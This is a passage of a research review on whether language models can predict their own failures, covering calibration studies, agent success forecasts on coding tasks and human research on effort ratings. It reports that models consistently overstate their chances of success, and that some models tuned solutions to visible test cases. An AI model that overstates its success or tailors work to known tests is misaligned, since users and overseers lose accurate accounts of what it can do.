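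Later results are also mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they will behave, although good performance did not simply carry over from one task or model to another. Like *Looking Inward*, these three papers mainly concern what a model will do, so they leave open whether a model knows when it will be wrong.

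### Can a model predict its own failures better?

On ordinary sets of questions, a model generally can't predict its own correctness better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same. The two figures therefore give little evidence of whether either model can identify Llama's failures.

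When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. A more knowledgeable model can judge finished work better than the model that did it.

A more revealing test uses questions on which models differ. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or a different model's activations on the same question. Any two of their three main models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

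Probes on another model's activations generally did as well as probes on the model's own across the full sets of questions. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Here the model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage for facts and none for mathematics. The factual advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, as one would expect if the model's attempt to retrieve a fact leaves a trace.

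The advantage on factual questions is real but tiny. When the comparison included a larger fourth model, the model's own probe had an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best outside probe, averaged over layers. The reported percentages imply that the model's own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these contested questions. Even at the best layer, it was below 0.6. Part of the gap may also arise because the outside probe is misled by the other model's own chances of success, which point the wrong way on every contested question.

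This fits the small model-specific difference Kadavath and colleagues found between two models trained on different data. Models have some private information about their own factual recall, but it is far too weak to explain probes' good overall predictions.

### Do different models rate the same questions as hard?

In ongoing research described on its website, the company Pareto AI asked this question about stated confidence. Its *LLM Metacognition* covers 19 models and uses factual questions from SQuAD, a reading test, with the reading passages removed. Each model had to say, yes or no, whether it could answer a question correctly. Moran and Whiting, who work at the company, expanded this research into a paper with 20 models and six sets of questions, so the paper does not independently confirm the website's findings.

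Models that said yes more often were not clearly more accurate. The slope of the line relating average confidence to average accuracy was 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect match, and was not significantly different from zero (P = 0.5). The models were therefore poorly calibrated, but they may still discriminate between questions they get right and questions they get wrong.

To compare how the models ranked questions, Pareto AI assumed that each model has a hidden score for every question and says yes when the score passes that model's threshold. It estimated how closely the models' scores agreed. A single shared scale explained 55% of the variation between models. A second factor explained another 30%, but a similar one appeared in scrambled data, so it was probably an artefact of models that almost always give the same reply.

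A shared scale does not rule out self-knowledge. In the paper, one factor also explained about 68% of the variation in which SQuAD questions the models actually got right. If models tend to fail on the same questions, even perfectly accurate self-ratings would largely agree.

Moran and Whiting therefore looked at questions where one model said yes and another said no, and checked whether the more confident model did better. On SQuAD, the average correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.037, where 0 means no relationship. Even this weak correlation disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy, so the difference in confidence didn't help predict which of them would succeed.

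In mathematics, the apparent exception, the advantage was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one older type of model. The reasoning models were often solving the problem before predicting whether they could solve it. This can be a reliable way to predict success, but it takes about as much computation as doing the task.

The company also steered the activations of another model, Mistral-7B, to make it answer yes more or less often. By adjusting only the strength of the steering, the company could get Mistral-7B to give the same reply as each of the 19 models about 80% of the time. Agreement this high can arise by chance, because two models that each answer yes to 90% of questions at random would agree 82% of the time.

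Agreement between models doesn't show how each one arrives at its rating. A model might judge difficulty from the question, or it might detect its own trouble with questions that other models also find hard. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, provide some evidence for the second possibility. They compared signals from one model with the share of other models that failed each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Among problems the model itself solved, the rank correlation with that share was 0.49 for how much its answers varied when the problem was reworded, 0.54 for the length of its solution, and only 0.14 for token entropy.

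A signal can therefore come from a model's own behaviour yet mainly measure how hard the question is for everyone. By the standard of privileged access, such a signal does not count as introspection if an outsider can get the same information just as easily. It is still more than a judgement of how the question looks.

### How far does a guess at difficulty go?

A guess at difficulty can be useful even if it isn't introspection, as Pareto AI points out. In the earlier example, if model A declined the 40 questions it rated 1, its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 50% to 83%.

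If the signal is shared, though, other sources may be better than the model itself. Moran and Whiting asked selected models for the same yes-or-no judgement 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict success. They compared this with the average judgement of all the models and with a simple classifier based on features of the question's text, such as its length and readability. The table shows the AUROC of each.

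| Questions | Model | Own judgement | All models' average | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (SQuAD) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |
| Facts (SQuAD) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 |
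| Scientific code | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 |

The average of all the models' judgements was better than the model's own judgement in six of seven cases and almost equal in the other. This undermines the company's remark that running several models won't help. Even if they are all estimating how hard the question is, each makes its own errors, and averaging removes some of them.

The text classifier was close to chance on SQuAD, so superficial features of the wording do not explain why models can judge factual questions. Recognising that a fact is obscure takes knowledge of the subject. On law questions, however, the text classifier did much better than Gemini Flash, whose judgement was slightly worse than chance.

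The guess is least useful where a model's strengths differ from those of the typical model. On SQuAD, the correlation between the models' shared confidence and their shared success was 0.59 over all questions, but only 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed. In the example with models A and B, choosing the right model for every question would give 60 correct answers. Choosing by confidence would give only 50 on average, the same as using one model for everything, because the shared guess doesn't favor either model on the contested questions. These ratings can help a model decide whether to decline a question, but they can't help someone choose between two equally able models.

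The same problem would affect a model with unusual training. If developers gave a model extra training in tax law, but it still relied on a shared guess at difficulty, it would rate tax questions as hard and decline ones it could now answer. Pareto AI warns that a model's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar, high-stakes questions. That is plausible, but the website's experiments did not test it because they used only familiar factual questions.

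A record of the model's past successes and failures can add some information that the shared guess lacks. Xiao and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model on the records of eight models, telling it which model had produced each answer. When it judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers to exam questions, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained only on Llama's record. Most of what it learned evidently applied to several models. The method worked less well on new kinds of question, but results from 5% of the new set were enough to correct the calibration.

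## Can models forecast their success on coding and multi-step tasks?

Models can forecast their success on coding and multi-step tasks somewhat better than chance, but they expect to succeed far more often than they do. On longer tasks, their forecasts mostly separate easy tasks from hard ones, but poorly predict whether a particular attempt will succeed.

On many of these tasks, the model works as an agent. It acts in steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. A forecast made beforehand therefore has to cover steps the model has not yet chosen.

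### Forecasts on single coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on whether models can forecast their own success. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. A model read each task and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving it in a single attempt. The prompt included a warning that failing later would be a very serious mistake. The model wrote the code separately, and tests showed whether it worked.

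The experiment covered Llama, GPT and Claude models. Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that have it, because a reasoning model could solve the whole task before predicting whether it would succeed.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Among Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed a trend as general capability increased. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC seemed to rise, but most had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

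### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and found out whether it had succeeded. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

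Half of the contracts were solvable. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

$$\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Accepting everything or declining everything earns nothing, and perfect choices earn 50 cents per contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, though its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 had the same prompt and the same kind of failures, but its forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. AUROC fell in several smaller models.

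A model that accepts nearly every contract barely uses its forecasts, so it can earn more by being more selective, without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose its forecasts for the two kinds of task form bell curves one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. With a very low cutoff, it might accept 99% of the solvable contracts and 93% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 3 cents per contract. Moving the cutoff midway between the curves doesn't change how the forecasts rank the tasks, but the model now accepts 69% of the solvable contracts and 31% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 19 cents.

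The prompt described accepting a contract and then failing as overconfidence, and instructed models to be more judicious in future. Some of the improvement may therefore come from following this instruction, although GPT-4.1 did not follow it. The models that became more selective still forecast success on more than half of the contracts, on average.

The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. To make half the contracts solvable for every model, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the models in the original group had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, leaving out the 676 on which the models differed. A model could therefore choose perfectly by judging which tasks are hard for models in general, so good profits are not evidence that it knows its own particular strengths.

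### Rational choices from inflated forecasts

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' choices made sense given their forecasts. For each level of earnings so far, they found the forecast above which a model tended to accept. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

A threshold also shows how a model weighs gains against losses. At the threshold $p$, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If $u(w)$ is the value the model places on having earned $w$ dollars, then

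$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

A model that maximizes average profit has a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 80% means that the model gives losing a dollar four times as much weight as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse, with thresholds above 50%. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' choices were approximately rational but poor because the forecasts were inflated. If so, correcting the level of the forecasts would improve the decisions even if the models got no better at ranking tasks by their chance of success.

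The evidence for rationality is weaker than it sounds. Any thresholds strictly between 0 and 100% produce a value that rises with earnings, so models were almost certain to pass that part of the test. A model that accepts almost everything also fits a low threshold automatically. Models wrote the forecast immediately before the decision, in the same reply, so they may have just kept the two consistent.

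Risk aversion is also hard to distinguish from distrust of one's own forecasts. A model that had learned that it succeeds only 50% of the time when it forecasts 80% would accept only when its forecast was high. Its choices would look risk-averse, even though it was sensibly correcting for overconfidence.

### Does working on the task improve the forecast?

The third experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which an agent has to change existing code. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each problem. After every call they estimated their chance of solving the problem, and they gave a final estimate after submitting their work.

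Most models' forecasts did not improve as the models became familiar with a problem, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at the tasks, became much less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first tool call. Models that reasoned did not forecast any better than the others.

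The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on those they would fail. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the finished work.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared judgements of success made before, during and after the work on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. The judge was a separate agent running the same model as the agent doing the work. Before the work, the judge could read the code and the problem. During the work, it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed change. It could never run the code. In one version of the final judgement, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

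The table shows the AUROC and, in brackets, how many percentage points the average estimate was above the actual success rate.

| Time of judgement | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% solved) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% solved) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.62 (+35) | 0.53 (+77) | 0.64 (+37) |
| A quarter through | 0.53 (+32) | 0.49 (+65) | 0.62 (+31) |
| Halfway | 0.51 (+28) | 0.64 (+58) | 0.52 (+10) |
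| Three-quarters through | 0.53 (+12) | 0.64 (+45) | 0.52 (−10) |
| After | 0.58 (+39) | 0.51 (+55) | 0.55 (+34) |
| After, looking for bugs | 0.55 (+26) | 0.57 (+40) | 0.64 (+20) |

In the most widely quoted result, Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success after doing the work, but its actual success rate was 22%. Before the work, its estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room for them to vary between problems.

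For all three models, AUROC was higher before the work than after it, although the judge had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the judge's estimate and leads it to give less weight to how hard the problem is. In one case, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, citing a specific missing technical detail as a risk, and 82% after it was shown the code, which then failed. But with only 100 problems, the differences are not statistically significant. The interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

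Claude's average estimate fell to 17% three-quarters of the way through the work, then rose to 61% for the finished change. The fall was almost the same for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so it did little to distinguish them. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in Sonnet models, whose confidence rose. The prompts may explain the difference, since the judge had to look for signs of confusion in someone else's unfinished work, whereas the Sonnet models were rating their own.

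Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered estimates by about the same amount on successes and failures, and a simple statistical correction could have done this better. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered estimates more on failures, as we would expect if the models had become better at telling successes from failures, but those differences could be due to chance.

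### Do newer models expect too much as well?

Models from later in 2026 are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three open-weight models on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. Each model saw only the task description and estimated its chance of success five times. The paper compared the average estimate with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts.

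| Model | Parameters | Overestimate, TBLite | Overestimate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 9 billion | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 38 points | 41 points |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the harder set. All three models lowered their forecasts for it, but by less than their success rates fell.

GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. Some of that advantage comes from its higher success rate, which makes outcomes less uncertain. GLM-5.2 succeeded on about 73% of attempts, so forecasting 73% every time would have scored 0.20. The small models would have scored about 0.25 by always forecasting their own average success rates, so all three models would have done better that way.

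A model's forecast of its own success may depend little on which model makes it. On a task about authentication for a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The forecasts would match if both models were making the same guess about the task's difficulty, though a single task cannot establish that they were.

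The strongest public models make a similar error on much longer tasks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could test their work on some cases, but their final scores depended on hidden ones. They overestimated their final scores by 21 points on average. They scored about 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, so a model that gave its visible score as its forecast would have been roughly as accurate. The models apparently did not allow for the possibility that a solution tuned to known cases would do worse on new ones.

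Time forecasts can be accurate on average without distinguishing short tasks from long ones. In a preliminary study, *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks, regardless of how long the tasks took. Opus's runs averaged 85 minutes, so its forecasts looked well calibrated overall, but GPT-5.5's runs averaged under 18 minutes, making its forecasts about four times too long. When one task took ten times as long as another, Opus's forecast for it was typically only about 1.7 times as long.

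### Telling tasks apart and telling attempts apart

Barkan and Kaddour and their colleagues pooled different tasks when calculating AUROC, so their figures do not show whether an agent can tell that a particular attempt is going badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested this by having an agent attempt each task several times.

The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It attempted 128 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and succeeded about 20% of the time. At every step it stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it would eventually succeed.

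When Hathidara compared different tasks, confidence over the first three steps predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Between successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 over those steps and 0.53 at the first step, which is close to chance. Only 20 tasks had both a success and a failure, so the within-task figures are imprecise. The 0.83 also partly reflects averaging, because it uses each task's mean confidence over several attempts, which a user watching a single attempt would not have.

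A step's position in the attempt can also distort the results. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so most late steps come from failures. A rule that ignored the agent's ratings and gave earlier steps higher scores had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, compared with 0.74 for the ratings. Over the first three steps, the same rule performed at chance, so the early figures are more informative.

### Training an agent on its own outcomes

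Hathidara then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher reward more likely. The agent made six attempts at each training task. If it stated confidence $c$ at some step, and the attempt ended with outcome $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), the basic reward for that confidence was

$$1-(c-Y)^2$$

This is 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score, and on average it is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 20% scores 0.84 on average and stating 50% scores 0.75. The four versions that Hathidara trained added terms to keep the ratings spread out or to weight successes and failures equally.

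| AUROC of stated confidence | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| All tasks pooled, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Within a task, first step | 0.53 | 0.45–0.60 |

Training made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, and it could do so earlier. Before training, the agent rated nearly every task about the same at the first step, before any feedback from the simulation. Training did not clearly improve its ability to tell attempts at the same task apart. The training method may be partly responsible, because when all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step of every attempt. This teaches the agent about the task but not how to distinguish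 between attempts.

Calibration improved much more than discrimination, with expected calibration error falling from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of this improvement could come from learning that success is rare. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The smaller gain in discrimination was still useful. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, while the agent's overall success rate stayed about the same.

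In a second simulation, TextWorld, training did appear to improve the within-task signal at the start of an attempt. But over the first three steps, the trained agent's within-task AUROC was only 0.51, compared with 0.52 for a control agent trained to give ratings in the right format but not to make them accurate. These results are only weak evidence that training on outcomes taught the agent to recognise a failing attempt.

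### When does a failing attempt become recognisable?

Larger coding agents also give little early sign of which attempts will fail. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs and trained outside monitors to predict success from the first part of each run. After 20,000 tokens, most agents in the main collection had already run tests, but the best-resourced monitor, a small language model, was no better than chance at predicting which attempts at a given task would succeed (within-task AUROC 0.50, interval 0.48 to 0.51).

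These monitors read only the record of the run, so the agent's activations might contain information they missed. But as with long reasoning, the outcome may also depend on steps the agent has not yet taken, which no early forecast can use.

On research tasks, models' confidence predicts success much better at the end than halfway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at each step. The average AUROC of that confidence was at most 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. The models often abandoned one line of search for another, so their earlier confidence applied to a search they had dropped. Confidence became more informative after the last switch.

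Judgments of finished coding work were often little better than chance, perhaps because an agent can't check code as conclusively as it can check the answer to a research question. An agent that finds a person matching every clue in a question has strong evidence that it is right, but code can look complete and still fail tests the agent has never seen. This explanation is untested, because the coding and research studies used different models and tasks.

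An agent's forecast can be useful for choosing tasks and still be useless for deciding when to give up on one. This distinction matters less for a short factual question, where the model often either has the fact or lacks it from the start. Choosing tasks well is valuable because most of the variation in the outcomes Srinivasan and colleagues studied was between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. In 216 of the 224 combinations of settings they tried, letting every run continue solved more problems, at a lower average cost, than giving up on the unpromising ones and starting again.

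## What do effort, ability and confidence ratings ask, and what do they predict in people?

A confidence rating is a judgment of whether an answer is right, an ability rating of whether one can do the task, and an effort rating of how hard one worked. In people, confidence ratings predict which answers are right better than effort ratings do, but effort ratings are better at predicting how long an answer took. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that effort ratings often predict language models' failures better than confidence ratings do, which is surprising given the pattern in people.

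Models' confidence ratings cluster near the top of the scale, apparently in part from habit, which is one reason to ask about something other than confidence. A question about effort might avoid that habit, because a low effort rating is not an outright claim to be right. Another reason, given by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, is that people judge themselves along several dimensions at once, so a single confidence number may leave out useful information.

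Bhattacharyya and colleagues took their other questions from cognitive appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate their situation. In 1985 the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth proposed eight dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy and perceived obstacles. Anger and guilt are both unpleasant, for example, but an angry person usually holds someone else responsible. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose six dimensions to add to confidence. Effort, ability and understanding concern competence, while pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance (whether the task helped one's aims) concern feelings. The theory is meant to distinguish emotions, so it gives little reason to expect the answers to predict mistakes.

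Effort ratings also have a longer history in cognitive load theory, which educational researchers use to design lessons. The theory starts from the limited capacity of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. To estimate how much of that capacity a task uses, researchers usually ask learners to rate their mental effort, often on a nine-point scale.

### Three questions that can have different answers

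Suppose a student who knows long multiplication spends two minutes on a problem and forgets to carry a digit. The student's ability is high and the effort moderate, but the answer is wrong. The same student might quickly guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question about an unfamiliar subject, with low ability and almost no effort.

Ability and confidence ratings usually agree, and differ mainly when someone makes a slip or a lucky guess. Effort is less directly related to the result, because hard work can end in success or failure. An effort rating can predict failure only if hard work and failure tend to occur together.

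### Effort that people choose and effort that tasks demand

What effort ratings predict depends on where the effort comes from. The psychologist Asher Koriat distinguishes data-driven effort, which the task requires, from goal-driven effort, which a person chooses to invest. A long list of words takes more effort to memorise than a short one, whatever the learner wants. A learner may also work harder on a list because it will be in the exam.

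The effort a task demands and the effort a person chooses to put in relate to success in opposite ways. Suppose a student spends 2 minutes on each easy problem and solves 90% of them, but spends 6 minutes on each hard problem and solves 50%. More effort goes with less success here because harder problems take more effort and are less likely to be solved. Now suppose the teacher doubles the marks for some of the hard problems, and the student spends 12 minutes on each of these and solves 70%. Among the hard problems, more effort now goes with more success. Across all the problems, time is a poor guide to success, since the success rate falls from 90% at 2 minutes to 50% at 6 minutes, then rises to 70% at 12 minutes. Chosen effort can also be wasted, which weakens its link with success but doesn't reverse it.

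Small changes in wording can affect which kind of effort people report. *Looking at Mental Effort Appraisals through a Metacognitive Lens* (Scheiter, Rakefet Ackerman and Hoogerheide, 2020) describes an experiment in which Koriat and colleagues changed only the labels on a scale. One version referred to how much study a paragraph "required" and the other to how much the reader "chose to invest". This changed how people interpreted their own effort. Yet most of the cognitive load studies that Scheiter and colleagues reviewed do not report the exact wording of their effort question. Endres, Bender and colleagues developed separate questions for the effort people invest and the load they experience, for use in several languages (*Developing the Mental Effort and Load–Translingual Scale (MEL-TS)*, 2025).

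People also differ in what they take effort to mean. In a study that Scheiter and colleagues discuss, students who believed that intelligence is fixed expected to remember less of the material that had taken them more effort, while students who believed that intelligence can grow expected to remember more of it. More effort actually went with poorer recall, so the second group was overconfident about the hardest items and underconfident about the easy ones.

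### How people infer ability from effort

If two pupils get the same mark but one worked twice as long, most adults would conclude that the one who worked less is more able. A result depends on both ability and effort, so someone who knows the result and either ability or effort can estimate the other.

Karabenick and Heller, cited in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' review of the human research, found signs that children as young as first grade think of effort and ability as inversely related. As they get older, children learn to infer effort from ability and outcome, and ability from effort and outcome. John Nicholls found in 1978 that children's ratings of their own academic ability also predict their results better as they age.

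In 1984 Nicholls argued that how people infer their ability from effort depends on the setting. In a competition, or a test of a skill they value, people judge their ability from past and present performance and treat it as separate from effort. Without competition, they judge it from how much they feel they have learned and how hard they have tried, so they don't separate ability from effort. High effort could therefore lower a person's ability rating in an exam but raise it in a hobby.

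Much of this research compares one student with another, so it provides little evidence on whether an ability rating can show which of a person's answers are wrong. Even for comparing students, the ratings may add little to a test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite evidence that a battery of cognitive tests strongly predicts secondary-school results, and that students' self-ratings add nothing once the test scores are known.

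### Which rating best predicts a right answer?

Three online experiments with 746 participants compared effort and confidence item by item. One used 17 word problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, a row of 25 soldiers standing 3 metres apart is 72 metres long, but 75 comes to mind first. Another used 30 puzzles in which participants had to find the one geometric piece not needed to make a shape. The third used 36 problems about mentally rotating objects.

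After each item, participants gave a rating from a low value to 100. Each person always rated the same thing: the effort they had invested, the effort the problem had required, its difficulty, or their confidence in the answer. The table shows correlations across each person's items, averaged over the three experiments.

| Rating | Correlation with time taken | Correlation with being right | Pairs ranked correctly |
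|---|---|---|---|
| Effort invested | 0.49 | −0.18 | 59% |
| Effort required | 0.46 | −0.25 | 63% |
| Difficulty | 0.41 | −0.32 | 66% |
| Confidence | −0.21 | 0.41 | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the correlations between ratings and correctness. Among pairs of one right and one wrong answer that the same person rated differently, it gives the share in which the ratings correctly indicated which answer was right. This is an AUROC with ties excluded. It measures within-task discrimination, because each person did only one kind of task.

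Confidence predicted correctness significantly better than either effort rating, while both effort ratings correlated more strongly with time than confidence did. Difficulty ratings predicted correctness nearly as well as confidence ratings, and the difference could be due to chance. Invested effort was the weakest predictor on the misleading word problems, where its correlation with correctness was only −0.06, plausibly because people reach the wrong answer to such problems quickly, so low effort doesn't indicate success.

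Higher ratings of invested effort were still associated with failure on average, although in theory the effort people choose to invest should help them succeed. Participants may have chosen to work harder on difficult items, or may have thought the question was about difficulty. The experiments cannot show whether effort ratings predict anything beyond what confidence ratings do, because no participant gave both.

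A meta-analysis suggests that effort ratings have only a weak indirect link to learning results. David, Biwer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes*, combined studies in which learners rated their effort and judged how well they had learned. When rated effort was one standard deviation higher, their judgements of learning were 0.19 standard deviations lower. When those judgements were one standard deviation higher, actual results were 0.29 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link between effort and results, which David and colleagues put at −0.05.

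According to *Cognitive Load and Challenges in Self-regulation*, an editorial on the meta-analysis, learners' judgements fully accounted for the link between effort and results. If so, the effort rating adds almost nothing once the learner's judgement is known. Neither the wording of the effort question nor the timing of the judgement made a significant difference. This seems to conflict with Koriat's result, but there may have been too few studies of each type to detect an effect.

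### When high effort is a misleading sign

Learners may be wrong to treat effort as a sign of poor learning. In *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (Kirk-Johnson, 2019), people tried two study methods, such as testing themselves and rereading, then chose one for future use. People who found a method more effortful rated it as less effective and were less likely to choose it. But in the study that measured long-term memory, those who chose the more effortful method remembered more.

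Effort ratings can also be biased. When experimenters told some people they had done well and others they had done badly, regardless of their actual performance, the first group reported less effort. People may therefore base their effort ratings partly on how well they think they did, which would make these ratings an indirect measure of confidence.

Scheiter and colleagues point out that such biases are hard to measure. Researchers can check confidence against the right answer, but they have no agreed measure of how much effort a person made. Pupil size and skin conductance change with mental effort, but also with emotion. Effort also has no natural maximum, so researchers can't determine whether a rating of 7 out of 9 is too high. They can still check whether ratings rise and fall with other measures of effort, or with success.

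### What Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked the models

In the main experiments, each model gave its ratings in the same reply as its answer. In a separate experiment on abstention, the model gave ratings first and then chose whether to answer.

| Rating | After the task | Before the task |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "how confident are you that you solved the task correctly?" | "How confident are you that you can solve the task correctly?" |
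| Ability | "how well would you rate your ability to solve the given task?" | "what do you think of your ability to solve the task correctly?" |
| Effort | "how much effort did you expend to answer the provided question" | "how much effort will you need to expend to solve the task correctly?" |

After the task, the models rated their confidence last so that it could not influence the other ratings, though those ratings could still influence confidence. This influence seems to have mattered little, because four models gave very similar ratings on a smaller set of tasks when asked for only one rating at a time. Agreement between the two formats was at least 0.88 for effort, ability and confidence, where 1 is perfect.

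Bhattacharyya and colleagues say they meant to ask about goal-driven effort, because the effort a task demands reflects its objective difficulty and not the model's capability. Their reason is only partly true, since a task may demand much more of one solver than of another. They also treat a high effort rating as a sign of failure, which suits demanded effort better than goal-driven effort. In people, invested effort was the weakest of the four predictors.

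The effort question asked after the task fits their aim only loosely, because "did you expend" could refer to effort the model chose to make or effort the task required. The version asked before the task uses the word "need", which makes it closer to a question about the task, and a model could answer it by judging how hard the task looks. If effort ratings work differently before and after a task, the cause could therefore be the change in wording as well as the timing. The ability question changes much less between the two versions.

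### What could effort mean for a language model?

A person can concentrate harder on one question than on another, but a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it answers in a single word, without reasoning first, its work varies little from question to question, so an effort rating has little variation to measure.

Reasoning models vary in how much they compute because they can write more or less before answering. Writing 10,000 tokens takes at least ten times as much computation as writing 1,000. Both of Koriat's kinds of effort have a rough counterpart in these models. Harder problems tend to lead to longer reasoning, much as demanding tasks require more effort from people. Choosing a higher reasoning setting resembles a person's decision to try harder, except that the user makes the choice instead of the model.

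The two counterparts relate to success in opposite ways, as they do in people. GPT-OSS-20B became more accurate in mathematics when Lugoloobi and colleagues raised its reasoning setting. But *Thinking Out Loud* found that, across different science questions, answers with longer reasoning were less often right.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the models' effort ratings and the length of their responses, so the ratings do not seem to simply report length. As with stated confidence, a model might be repeating how people describe such tasks, or the rating might reflect something in the model's activations that has no close human equivalent.

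Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the models no definition of effort or ability. They treated every rating as a functional signal, judging it only by how well it predicted the model's performance. They did not have people rate the same tasks, so their results cannot show whether models use the word "effort" as people do.

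## Do effort and ability ratings predict a model's failures better than confidence?

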